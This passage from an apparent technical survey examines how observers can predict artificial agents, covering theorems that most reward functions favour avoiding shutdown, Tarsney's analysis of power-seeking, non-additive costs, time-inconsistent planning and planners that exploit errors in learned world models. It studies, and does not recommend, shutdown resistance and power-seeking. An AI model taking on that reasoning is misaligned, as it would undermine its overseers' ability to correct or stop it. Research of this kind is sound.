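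The proof again swaps rewards. If shutting down is best, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of the n states, since the agent can collect their rewards repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of them makes carrying on better than shutting down. Because training never reached these states, the new reward function still fits everything the agent did in training. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that fit the same behaviour but favour carrying on.

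A state counts towards n only if the agent's future visits to it, after discounting, are worth more than one immediate visit. Suppose the agent needs ten moves to reach a state and can then stay there. With γ = 0.9, its future visits are worth 3.9 immediate ones, so the state counts, but with γ = 0.5 they are worth only 0.004, so it doesn't. The theorem therefore gives a higher figure for agents that care more about the distant future.

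Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that rewards are never negative matters especially for cost-minimisers. Under this assumption, staying on never makes an agent worse off. But if a delivery robot incurs a cost for every step and its costs stop when it is switched off, switching off at once may be its lowest-cost option. Its designers would have to add a cost for undelivered parcels to keep it working.

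The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful. A training process probably favours some of the goals that fit over others, and those might treat shutdown in similar ways. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifications they would like future work to examine. The 90% figure is a proportion of possible goals, and an observer who uses it as the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown is assuming a random draw.

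### When power predicts a choice

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses two philosophers who doubt that these results support the broader thesis. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. He also warns against making the thesis true by definition, as happens if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up. David Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning don't establish what they are supposed to and don't strongly support fears of catastrophe.

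Tarsney agrees that the theorems make narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and looks for a more general result. His agents choose between two positions, each offering a set of *lotteries*. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, such as a 70% chance of delivering the parcel and a 30% chance of breaking down. The agent maximises expected utility, but the observer knows nothing about which outcomes it prefers. How much the observer can predict depends on how the two positions compare.

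| What the more powerful position offers | What an observer can predict |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | The agent is more likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve each one in any direction | The agent will almost certainly choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, but only after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
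| Room to improve in any direction, but only after relabelling the outcomes | The agent is more likely than not to choose it |

The result in the second row answers part of Gallow's objection. It is simple to prove, but it implies that the agent will accept a small enough risk to gain power. Tarsney also applies the table to survival. An agent that has been destroyed has one lottery left. If it had survived, it could have had roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival typically gives it the chance to get a better one.

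But most real choices open some options and close others, and the rows might not cover them. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict which one an agent will probably choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

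An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to the second, where it has a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that likes only one outcome chooses the second position, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 in the first. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict the choice.

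The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could not do better in any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict a lot about superhuman agents that could realistically gain such power, unless the attempt would greatly set back their goals or they already expect to do very well without it. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky.

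Even then, an observer can't assume that the agent will take power away from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else. So each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. To predict a conflict, the observer would also have to know that the agents want different things and won't give way.

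## When costs do not add up step by step

When costs are additive, an observer who finds the delivery robot at the northern junction can ignore how it got there, because the cost of 2 it has already incurred is part of the total whatever it does next. The robot also has no reason to abandon a lowest-cost route halfway unless something unexpected happens, since a lower-cost way to finish would have lowered the cost of the whole route.

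Both conclusions depend on the total being a sum of step costs. Many things customers and designers care about, such as meeting a deadline, aren't sums. To predict an agent with a goal like that, an observer may need to know its past, and sometimes even the agent's own plan doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

### Which preferences fit a sum

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over *histories*, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the agent acts as if it were minimising the expected value of some total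 cost, but that total could depend on the whole history in any way. A fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, lets us split the total into a cost for each step.

Under the fifth condition, adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and a robot faces a day that costs 3 or a day that costs 20, with equal probability. It must choose in advance which of the two would start with a charging stop that costs 1. The expected cost is (4 + 20)/2 = 12 if the stop is added to the low-cost day and (3 + 21)/2 = 12 if it is added to the high-cost day, so the robot must be indifferent. If a stop does more harm on a high-cost day, a plain sum of costs can't describe the robot's preferences.

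Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a similar result in two stages. Their weaker condition, *memorylessness*, requires only that the past never changes which of two futures the agent prefers. The total then has the form

total cost = cost of this step + m × (cost of everything after it)

where m is a positive multiplier that belongs to the step. Suppose a muddy road doubles every later cost. Two onward roads that would have cost 4 and 5 now cost 8 and 10, but the first is still cheaper. A stronger condition, *additivity*, sets every multiplier to 1 and gives the plain sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memorylessness is enough for some optimal policy to depend only on the current state, provided the long-run totals exist. So an observer who only wants to predict the next action can ignore the past even when the costs don't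 quite add up.

When the fifth condition fails, we can still write the total as a sum by assigning each step the amount it adds to the total, given everything that came before. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, calculating that amount can require a complete memory of the past, which an observer who has just arrived doesn't have.

### Two trips to the same door

Suppose a robot has to deliver the two halves of a bookcase, one per trip, to a house with a left door and a right door. It can use either door, but both halves must go to the same one. Before each trip the robot is in the same state, at the depot with half a bookcase.

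Let a trip to the left door cost l and a trip to the right door cost r. Two left trips cost 2l, two right trips cost 2r, and one of each costs l + r, which is the average of 2l and 2r. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from, so no choice of l and r makes the mixed deliveries cost more than both of the acceptable ones.

Discounting the second step by a factor γ doesn't help. Left then right costs l + γr, and right then left costs r + γl. Together they cost (1 + γ)(l + r), the same as the two acceptable deliveries together. The acceptable deliveries therefore can't both cost less than each mixed one, because their combined cost would then be lower.

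A designer could still get an acceptable result by giving the left door a lower cost, since the robot would then take both halves there. But if roadworks force the robot to leave the first half at the right door, it will still take the second half to the left door.

Including the first choice in the state fixes this. On the second trip, going to the same door as before can then cost 0 and going to the other door can cost 1. The costs add up again, so every result for additive costs applies to the enlarged state.

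However, this makes the robot harder to predict for an observer who can't see its memory. Suppose the robot picks the first door at random. An observer who watches only second trips will see it go left and right equally often from what looks like the same state. Fitting a Boltzmann model to these trips would give β = 0, the value for an agent that chooses at random. Someone who had seen the first trip could have predicted the second with certainty.

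The goal determines how much memory the state needs. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon describe someone walking to a park. If they only want to get there, all routes are equivalent, but if they also want coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass their favourite café. For the bookcase, the robot needs to remember only whether the first half went left, went right or is still at the depot. Ten left-or-right trips have 1,024 possible histories, so an observer would find it much easier to work out where the first half is than to reconstruct every trip.

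An agent may also have to learn what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet been served. With its algorithms, an agent learns a small memory device that tracks such conditions, and the device's current setting becomes part of the state. Nobody can observe that setting directly in the environment. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), earlier methods failed when rewards were noisy, because they either found no device that fitted the agent's experience or built an enormous one that fitted the noise. An observer trying to infer an agent's memory from noisy behaviour would probably have the same problem. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the most general case, in which both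 the reward and the next observation can depend on the entire history.

### How often a sum fails

The bookcase example adapts a puzzle from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In their version, an agent moves between two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

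"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. It proves that each can specify tasks that no reward based only on the current step can express. It also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In tests on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

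Not all of these failures affect prediction. One example requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so their account treats them as equally good; an observer would never see the difference either.

Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately although no single reward function expresses it in both. This result matters more than the earlier ones for predicting an agent in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove something similar about instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer with a known map can list the places from which return is impossible and attach a cost to each, but the list will be wrong on a different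 map. An observer who inferred those costs in one building could predict a robot correctly there but mispredict it in another.

### Risk and competing objectives

Suppose a customer cares only whether the parcel arrives within 10 minutes, and the robot minimises the probability of being late. From the northern junction, one road always takes 5 minutes, and another takes 3 or 9 with equal probability. If the robot reaches the junction after 4 minutes, it takes the reliable road and arrives in a total of 9 minutes. If it reaches the junction after 6 minutes, the reliable road would certainly make it late, so it takes the other road, which gives it an even chance of arriving on time.

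Under fixed step costs, the expected cost of each road doesn't depend on the time, so these costs can't reproduce both choices. To predict the robot's choice, an observer needs to know the time as well as the robot's position.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discounts of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Standard models of risk aversion, such as taking a logarithm or an exponential of the total, change the total in other ways, so no reward based on the current step can express them. The result is about rankings of every conceivable history, so particular environments that allow only some histories can be exceptions. On a map shaped like a tree, for example, the robot's position reveals its whole past, so costs attached to positions can take that past into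 account.

They also show that a single reward function can represent several objectives only if it combines them as a weighted sum. For example, a robot can minimise 3 × time + 1 × battery use by adding up the cost of each step. But if it serves two customers and tries to minimise the larger of their total delays, which customer it should favour next depends on who has waited longer so far. The result also means that a single reward function cannot represent putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops separate axioms for this ordering.

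This standard is strict because the single reward has to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. An observer may only need to know the best policy. With finitely many states and actions, giving safety a large enough weight leads to the same best policy as putting safety first, so an observer can use a weighted sum to predict the agent even though it misdescribes the agent's goal. But a weight that is large enough on one map may be too small on another.

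A deadline requires memory, but some attitudes to risk can also make an agent choose a higher cost when a lower one is available. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, recast here as costs, traffic costs the robot 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot then chooses between a road that costs 0 and one that costs 1. It minimises the average total cost plus 4 times the variance. If it always takes the free road, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, for a score of 1.5. If it takes the free road after heavy traffic and the other road after light traffic, the total is always 1, for a score of 1. The second plan is the best one, even though it deliberately adds an avoidable cost of 1 after light traffic.

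But once the traffic turns out to be light, no uncertainty remains. A robot that replans at that point will compare a cost of 0 with a cost of 1 and take the free road. To predict its route, an observer would have to know whether the robot replans or sticks to its original plan.

The same thing can happen with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common measure that averages the cost over, say, the worst 5% of outcomes. According to *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), minimising the CVaR of the total cost can lead to inconsistent choices over time, and existing methods avoid this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) explains that an agent that applies the measure to individual steps instead of the total can be very sensitive to one terrible step in the distant future, which would hardly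 affect a discounted total.

### Plans that the agent itself abandons

An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it abandons an earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new and no one has changed its cost function. The best-known cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides each cost by 1 plus the delay. Psychologists and economists use it to describe people who plan to do an unpleasant job next week and then put it off when next week comes.

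Suppose the robot needs a service, which costs 5 on day 10 or 8 on day 12. These are the discounted costs as the robot sees them on different days:

| Day of decision | Service on day 10 | Service on day 12 | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/13 = 0.62 | day 10 |
| 7 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 8/6 = 1.33 | day 10 |
| 8 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 8/5 = 1.60 | day 12 |
| 10 | 5/1 = 5 | 8/3 = 2.67 | day 12 |

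An observer who reads the robot's schedule during the first week will expect a service on day 10. The schedule correctly records the plan the robot prefers at that time, but the robot will postpone the service and incur a cost of 8.

With ordinary discounting, each day that passes multiplies both discounted costs by the same factor, 1/γ, so their ranking can't change. Whenever the robot considers the question, it chooses day 10 if γ is above about 0.79 and day 12 if γ is below that.

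The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that if the discount depends only on the delay, only ordinary discounting is always consistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent exactly when its weights for the remaining dates are always proportional to its original weights for those dates. A robot could therefore use the hyperbolic formula consistently by calculating the weights once, on day 0, and keeping them. Day 10 would always have a weight of 1/11 and day 12 a weight of 1/13.

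Lattimore and Hutter also give an example of how badly an inconsistent agent can do. The agent can take a reward now or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next waits at the first step, intending to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it waits again, intending to collect 3/4 at the third. It does the same at every later step, so it never collects anything. An agent with ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4.

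Limited search can therefore cause time inconsistency too. Another example is the robot that planned to take the bridge but took the tunnel once its search reached one leg further. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth but seldom seem to have serious problems as a result, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a working planner that postponed endlessly. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned to collect a small immediate reward for one more step and then leave for a larger, delayed one. At the next step it made the same plan again. Someone reading its plans could have predicted its next action every time, but never when it would leave. The agent was consistent at every other hyperbolic setting tested, so this kind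 of discounting causes reversals only with certain combinations of rewards and delays.

### Binding a later self, or planning around it

Knowing that an agent discounts hyperbolically isn't enough to predict it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that when preferences change over time, a "better" policy no longer has one clear meaning, so an agent can use the same discount formula in several ways. Three of these ways lead to different predictions about the service.

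A *precommitted* agent settles its plan on day 0 and can't revise it, so it has the service on day 10, at a cost of 5. A *naive* agent makes the same plan and wrongly assumes that it will keep to it, but has the service on day 12, at a cost of 8. A *sophisticated* agent foresees on day 0 that it will postpone the service. If it can't prevent this, it plans for day 12, also at a cost of 8.

If a garage offers a binding appointment for day 10, the sophisticated agent will pay up to about 0.16 for it on day 0. That is the difference in value between the two dates (0.62 − 0.45, subtracted before rounding). The naive agent will pay nothing, because it already expects to turn up on day 10.

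*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a similar difference between two people choosing where to eat. Alice, who is naive, heads for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and behaves differently. Alice's route is a poor way to reach either the café or the shop, so an observer who assumes she is consistent will struggle to find any preference that explains it. The Boltzmann model doesn't automatically solve this problem, because Pitis takes consistency over time as an axiom when deriving the model for sequences of choices.

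A sophisticated agent's plan is a better guide to its later behaviour than a naive agent's plan, because it already allows for what the agent will want later. The plan may still be poor by the agent's original standards. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) notes that a sophisticated agent still favours its present self and just has a more realistic view of how its later selves will respond.

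The plan may not be unique either. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's choices at different times as moves by different players in a game, and prove that there is at least one policy that no player would want to depart from. The agent that can see only two steps has exactly two such policies. It waits if it expects its next self to take the reward, and takes the reward now if it expects its next self to wait, because it can't see any further ahead. So it could take the reward at odd steps and wait at even ones, or the reverse. The first policy yields 1/2 and the second yields 2/3. An agent that can choose between them at the start will prefer the second, but an observer who knows only the rewards and the discounting can't be sure that the agent gets to choose.

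### Risk and delay in trained agents

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an early deep reinforcement learning agent with hyperbolic discounting. It learned values for several ordinary discounts at once and combined them to approximate the hyperbolic one. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this agent restarts its discounting at every step, so it isn't guaranteed to be optimal for any single objective. Their agent keeps optimising the objective it had at the start, as a precommitted agent would. Its state therefore has to include the time and the reward accumulated so far.

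They compared the two approaches on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The consistent agent did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%. An inconsistent agent that also knew the time did considerably worse than the consistent one, so the gain didn't come just from knowing the time. An observer of the consistent agent has more to keep track of, because the agent can act differently on the same screen depending on the time or the score so far.

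Moghimi and colleagues also show that an observer can predict little from the rewards alone. In a small grid, an agent chooses among six exits with different payoffs, risks and distances. They calculated the best exit for three attitudes to risk, each combined with ordinary or hyperbolic discounting. Each of the six combinations led to a different exit. Hyperbolic discounting made the agent that ignored risk choose a nearer exit, but made both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one.

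In some cases the history matters less over time. Moghimi and colleagues prove that for a class of smooth attitudes to risk, with rewards that are bounded and discounted heavily enough, the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of an agent that ignores risk. An observer may therefore be able to go back to adding up expected costs late in a long task.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) think that researchers have explored only a small fraction of the ways to connect rewards with preferences. They mention recent work that uses accumulated reward to express goals such as keeping a running total within a range.

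The evidence on language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. But every question compared a payment now with one later, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would abandon a plan as its date approached. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports discount rates that varied greatly from trial to trial and often missed the theoretical point of indifference by a factor of 100 to 400. In the 4-billion-parameter model it studied, reasoning before answering reinforced a bias towards the present, with justifications such as the risk of inflation over a seven-day delay. If larger models vary as much, an observer can't predict their choices from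 any discount curve.

Bogdanov (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded when each agent first claimed a reward instead of continuing to wait. He analysed 13,780 written deliberations from agents that chose to end the episode. Agents that claimed early tended to give impulsive reasons, while those that claimed later tended to mention fatigue or costs and benefits. Longer deliberations more often contained arguments both for waiting and for claiming. Because all of these agents had stopped waiting, the sample can't show how often agents that argue for waiting go on to wait, but it does show that an agent can argue for waiting and claim the reward in the same turn.

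## When the environment model is learned

So far, the delivery robot has planned with a map it was given. Many newer robots instead learn a *world model* from recorded experience and plan by using it to predict what each action will lead to. An observer then has to work out what the agent expects to happen, which can differ from what would really happen.

Suppose the northern road has a cost of 6 and the southern road has a cost of 7. The robot has driven north only twice, both times in unusually heavy traffic, so it estimates the northern road's cost at 9 and goes south. An observer with a perfect map and the right cost function would predict that the robot goes north. The observer will keep being wrong, because the robot won't correct its estimate unless it drives north again. To predict the robot's choice, the observer would need its records of those two trips.

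*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) traced a similar error in DINO-WM, a published world model. In the Wall task, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In the training data, one unit of action moved the agent two units in the video frames but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and passed the usual accuracy check, but it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Someone who knew the rooms, the goal and the planning program would have had no reason to expect those actions without also finding the mistake in the data.

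The position of a camera can affect an agent's predictions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that plans using a world model and images from one uncalibrated camera. The model has to infer from the image which direction each command will move the arm, but the robot's base is often out of shot, so the image doesn't fully determine the direction. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

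### Actions that gather information

Under *partial observability*, an agent can't see everything that matters about its situation. The standard approach is to plan using a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in, as the state. The Bellman equation then applies as before, except that an action can now be worth taking even if all it does is change the belief.

Suppose the main road to a customer costs 7. A shortcut costs 4 if it is open, but if it is closed the robot has to turn back, for a total of 12. Driving up a hill and back costs 1 and lets the robot see whether the shortcut is open. The expected costs depend on the probability the robot assigns to the shortcut being open.

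| Robot's probability that the shortcut is open | Main road | Try the shortcut | Hill first | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 10.4 | 7.4 | main road |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | hill |
| 0.9 | 7 | 4.8 | 5.3 | shortcut |

The trip up the hill doesn't bring the parcel any closer to the customer, so an observer who knows that the shortcut is open would find it pointless. An observer trying to infer the robot's goal might conclude that a customer lives on the hill. To predict the trip, an observer needs to know that the robot's probability is between 1/3 and 0.8. An observer can rule out the trip without knowing the probability if nothing the robot might see would change its choice. For example, if the shortcut had a cost of 8 even when open, the robot would have no reason to look.

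An agent that will repeat a job many times can also gain by *exploring*, which means trying an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. Suppose the robot knows a road that costs 7, and a new road costs either 5 every time or 11 every time, with equal probability. The new road has an expected cost of 8, so a robot with one delivery left takes the known road. A robot with ten deliveries left tries the new road once and then uses whichever road is better, for an expected total of 8 + 9 × 6 = 62 instead of 70. To predict the first trip, an observer would have to know how many deliveries the robot expects to make. After that trip, an observer who saw the new road's cost can predict the other nine.

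### How small errors in the model grow

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives an example in which a tiny error about the environment reverses the best action. A treadmill leads to an upper room with a reward of 10, and a lower room has a reward of 1. Suppose the agent's top speed is 1 metre per second. If the treadmill runs against it at 0.99 metres per second, the agent should go up. At 1.01 metres per second, the treadmill carries it backwards, so it should go down. If the true speed is 1.01 but the agent's model puts it at 0.99, an error of about 2%, the agent can keep walking at the treadmill and earn nothing.

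A small error in the step costs can also reverse a choice, but only between actions with nearly equal totals, so the agent loses little. On the treadmill, the same small error can make the agent lose almost everything. Ingebrand and colleagues note that such reversals are rare, because a slight change makes no difference at most speeds.

The standard limit on the damage that model errors can do is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose every step costs between 0 and 1, the model's step costs are wrong by at most e, and in each state the model assigns at most a share d of the probability to the wrong next states. For any policy, the total cost that the model predicts then differs from the true total by at most

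e / (1 − γ) + γ · d / (1 − γ)²

The first term is the same as when only the costs are wrong. The second, which comes from errors about where actions lead, is larger because once the agent is in a state the model didn't predict, all the later predicted costs can be wrong, by up to 1/(1 − γ) in total. This can happen at every step, so the second term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the effective horizon.

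With d = 1% and exact step costs, the limit is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where no total can exceed 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, which tells an observer almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overcounts. It adds another misplaced 1% at every step, which eventually comes to more than all the probability there is. In fact, the model and the world still agree on at least (1 − d)^t of the probability after t steps, or 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. This gives a lower limit:

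1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − e) / [ 1 − γ(1 − d) ]

For the same two cases, the limits are now 0.83 and about 50. In general, these limits can't be reduced. For example, suppose a robot would run forever at no cost, but its model predicts a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, after which every step costs 1. At γ = 0.9, the model's total is wrong by 0.83, exactly the first limit.

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that plans perfectly in a wrong model does worse than the optimal policy by at most twice this limit. An observer who knows the true environment and the size of the model's errors can therefore bound the agent's cost, even without being able to predict its actions. But d has to cover the worst state, and on the treadmill a 2% error in speed makes d equal to 100%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the lemma that uses the model's error on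 its training data and adds a term that grows as the agent's policy moves away from the policy that collected the data.

### Why minimisation finds the model's mistakes

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated cost can lead a planner away from the data its model was learned from. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which here is the one whose cost it has underestimated most. The lowest of the 100 estimates averages about 7.5, so the chosen plan costs about 2.5 more than estimated, on average.

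This is *model exploitation*, although no part of the robot searches for errors. With 10 plans the average prediction would be 8.5, and with 10,000 it would be 6.1. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the name *optimizer's curse* for the general effect. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planners and gives σ√(2 log N) as the approximate size of the underestimate for N plans with errors of standard deviation σ. For 100 plans this gives 3.0, somewhat more than the true average of 2.5.

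An observer who reads the robot's forecast should therefore expect the true cost to be higher. In this example, they can still predict the true cost exactly, because every plan costs 10, but they can't predict which plan the robot will choose.

The robot can also end up with a worse plan. Suppose it has one more option, a familiar road that costs 8 and whose cost it knows exactly. It should take that road, but an unfamiliar plan will look better if any of the 100 has an error below −2, which has a 90% probability. The probability would be 21% with 10 unfamiliar plans and almost 100% with 1,000. Considering more plans therefore makes the robot less likely to take the best one, whereas when its map was right, searching further ahead tended to make its choice easier to predict for someone who knew the best route.

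As with errors in the cost function, an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. *CriticJEPA* (2026) shows that the extra cost of picking the wrong plan can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors across the plans. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) adds that a search ends up comparing nearly tied plans, so small differences in error decide the choice.

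Exploitation also weakens the earlier argument that a robot with a low-cost route won't drive through a high-cost flower bed. With a learned model, an observer can rule out only the plans that the robot's model predicts will cross the flower bed. The robot may take a tight corner and run over the flowers because its model wrongly predicted that the wheels would stay on the path. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this error, where the model underestimates a plan's cost, from a specification error, where the cost function leaves out the flowers.

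### Accurate models that plan badly

The accuracy of a learned world model can be a poor guide to how well an agent performs when it plans with that model. Designers usually train the model to predict the next state, then use it to choose actions, which is a different objective. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They found no clear relationship when they measured accuracy across the whole range of states, but the relationship was stronger when they measured accuracy only on recordings of expert performance.

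Lambert and colleagues then took one model of the cart and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do badly without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data improved slightly. The planner made similar plans with both models except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the action. Because they searched for the damaging change, the result shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is typical. However, a planner also searches, and it may find a similar weakness that nobody put there.

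A more accurate environment model still doesn't always lead to better planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) discusses three versions of a newer world model in a two-room navigation task. More accurate versions planned better over short distances, but the least accurate one planned best over long distances.

### Experiments with planners that learn from video

In most of these newer planners, a neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the world model predicts how an action will change those numbers, and the cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted result and a picture of the goal. Many use the *cross-entropy method* to find a low-cost plan. In their experiments, Tian and colleagues drew 300 random action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, drew 300 more that resembled those 30, and repeated this for 30 rounds.

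*V-JEPA 2* tested such a planner on real robot arms in two labs absent from its training data. Over ten trials per task in each lab, the arm always reached a target position, picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time, and grasped a box 25% of the time. In one reaching test, the model's lowest-cost action pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as the correct one. An observer who expected the correct action would have mispredicted that movement but still predicted the result, because the arm planned again after every action and finished within 4 cm of its target.

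Tian and colleagues measured exploitation by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. On 148 Wall problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost fell throughout. After round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in earlier rounds. In one case, the plan after 10 rounds reached the goal, but the plan after 30 ended on the wrong side of the wall. An observer could not predict even which room the agent would end up in without knowing when the search stops.

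In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the agent failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems it had previously solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The planner's predicted cost gave little warning of failure. On the Wall task, it distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked no better than chance.

A planner can also use *gradients*, which show how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that planning with gradients exploited DINO-WM badly in a maze, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and real results. Tian and colleagues also found no exploitation by the cross-entropy method in that maze, but the results on Wall show that this doesn't hold for every task.

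Agrawal and colleagues attribute the problem to a *train-test gap*, meaning that the model learns from expert movements but the planner uses it to predict the results of movements that no expert would make. Carrying out the planner's own plans in a simulator and training the model on the results raised success in the maze from 68% to 88% but made no difference in two other tasks. Training on small disturbances chosen to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible worked better, with 98% success in the maze. This training made the predicted cost change more smoothly from one plan to the next, which left fewer false minimums where the planner could get stuck.

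Not every failure comes from exploitation. Jia and colleagues used the planner's cost function to score a solution they knew would work. If its predicted cost was lower than that of every plan the planner had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the world model had misjudged the plans. The search caused 29 of 34 failures in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, while the world model caused all 67 failures in Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The cost function distinguished success from failure well when applied to real results instead of predicted ones, so it was not the problem.

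Quadrupling the search raised the number of successes on the block task from 62 to 70 out of 96, but successes on Metaworld went from 45 to 43 out of 112. With a second world model, the Metaworld figure rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. An observer who sees a planner fail therefore can't assume that a faster computer would improve its behaviour.

### Plans that pass through impossible states

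Some agents plan by imagining a useful intermediate state and then trying to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the imagined state is impossible. Its agent crosses a grid with lava to collect a sword and a shield and defeat a monster. About 3% of the agent's imagined states could never exist, and about 5% were real but out of reach, such as a state without the sword when the agent already had it and couldn't drop it. If each state in a chain of five had an 8% chance of being impossible, 34% of chains would contain at least one impossible state.

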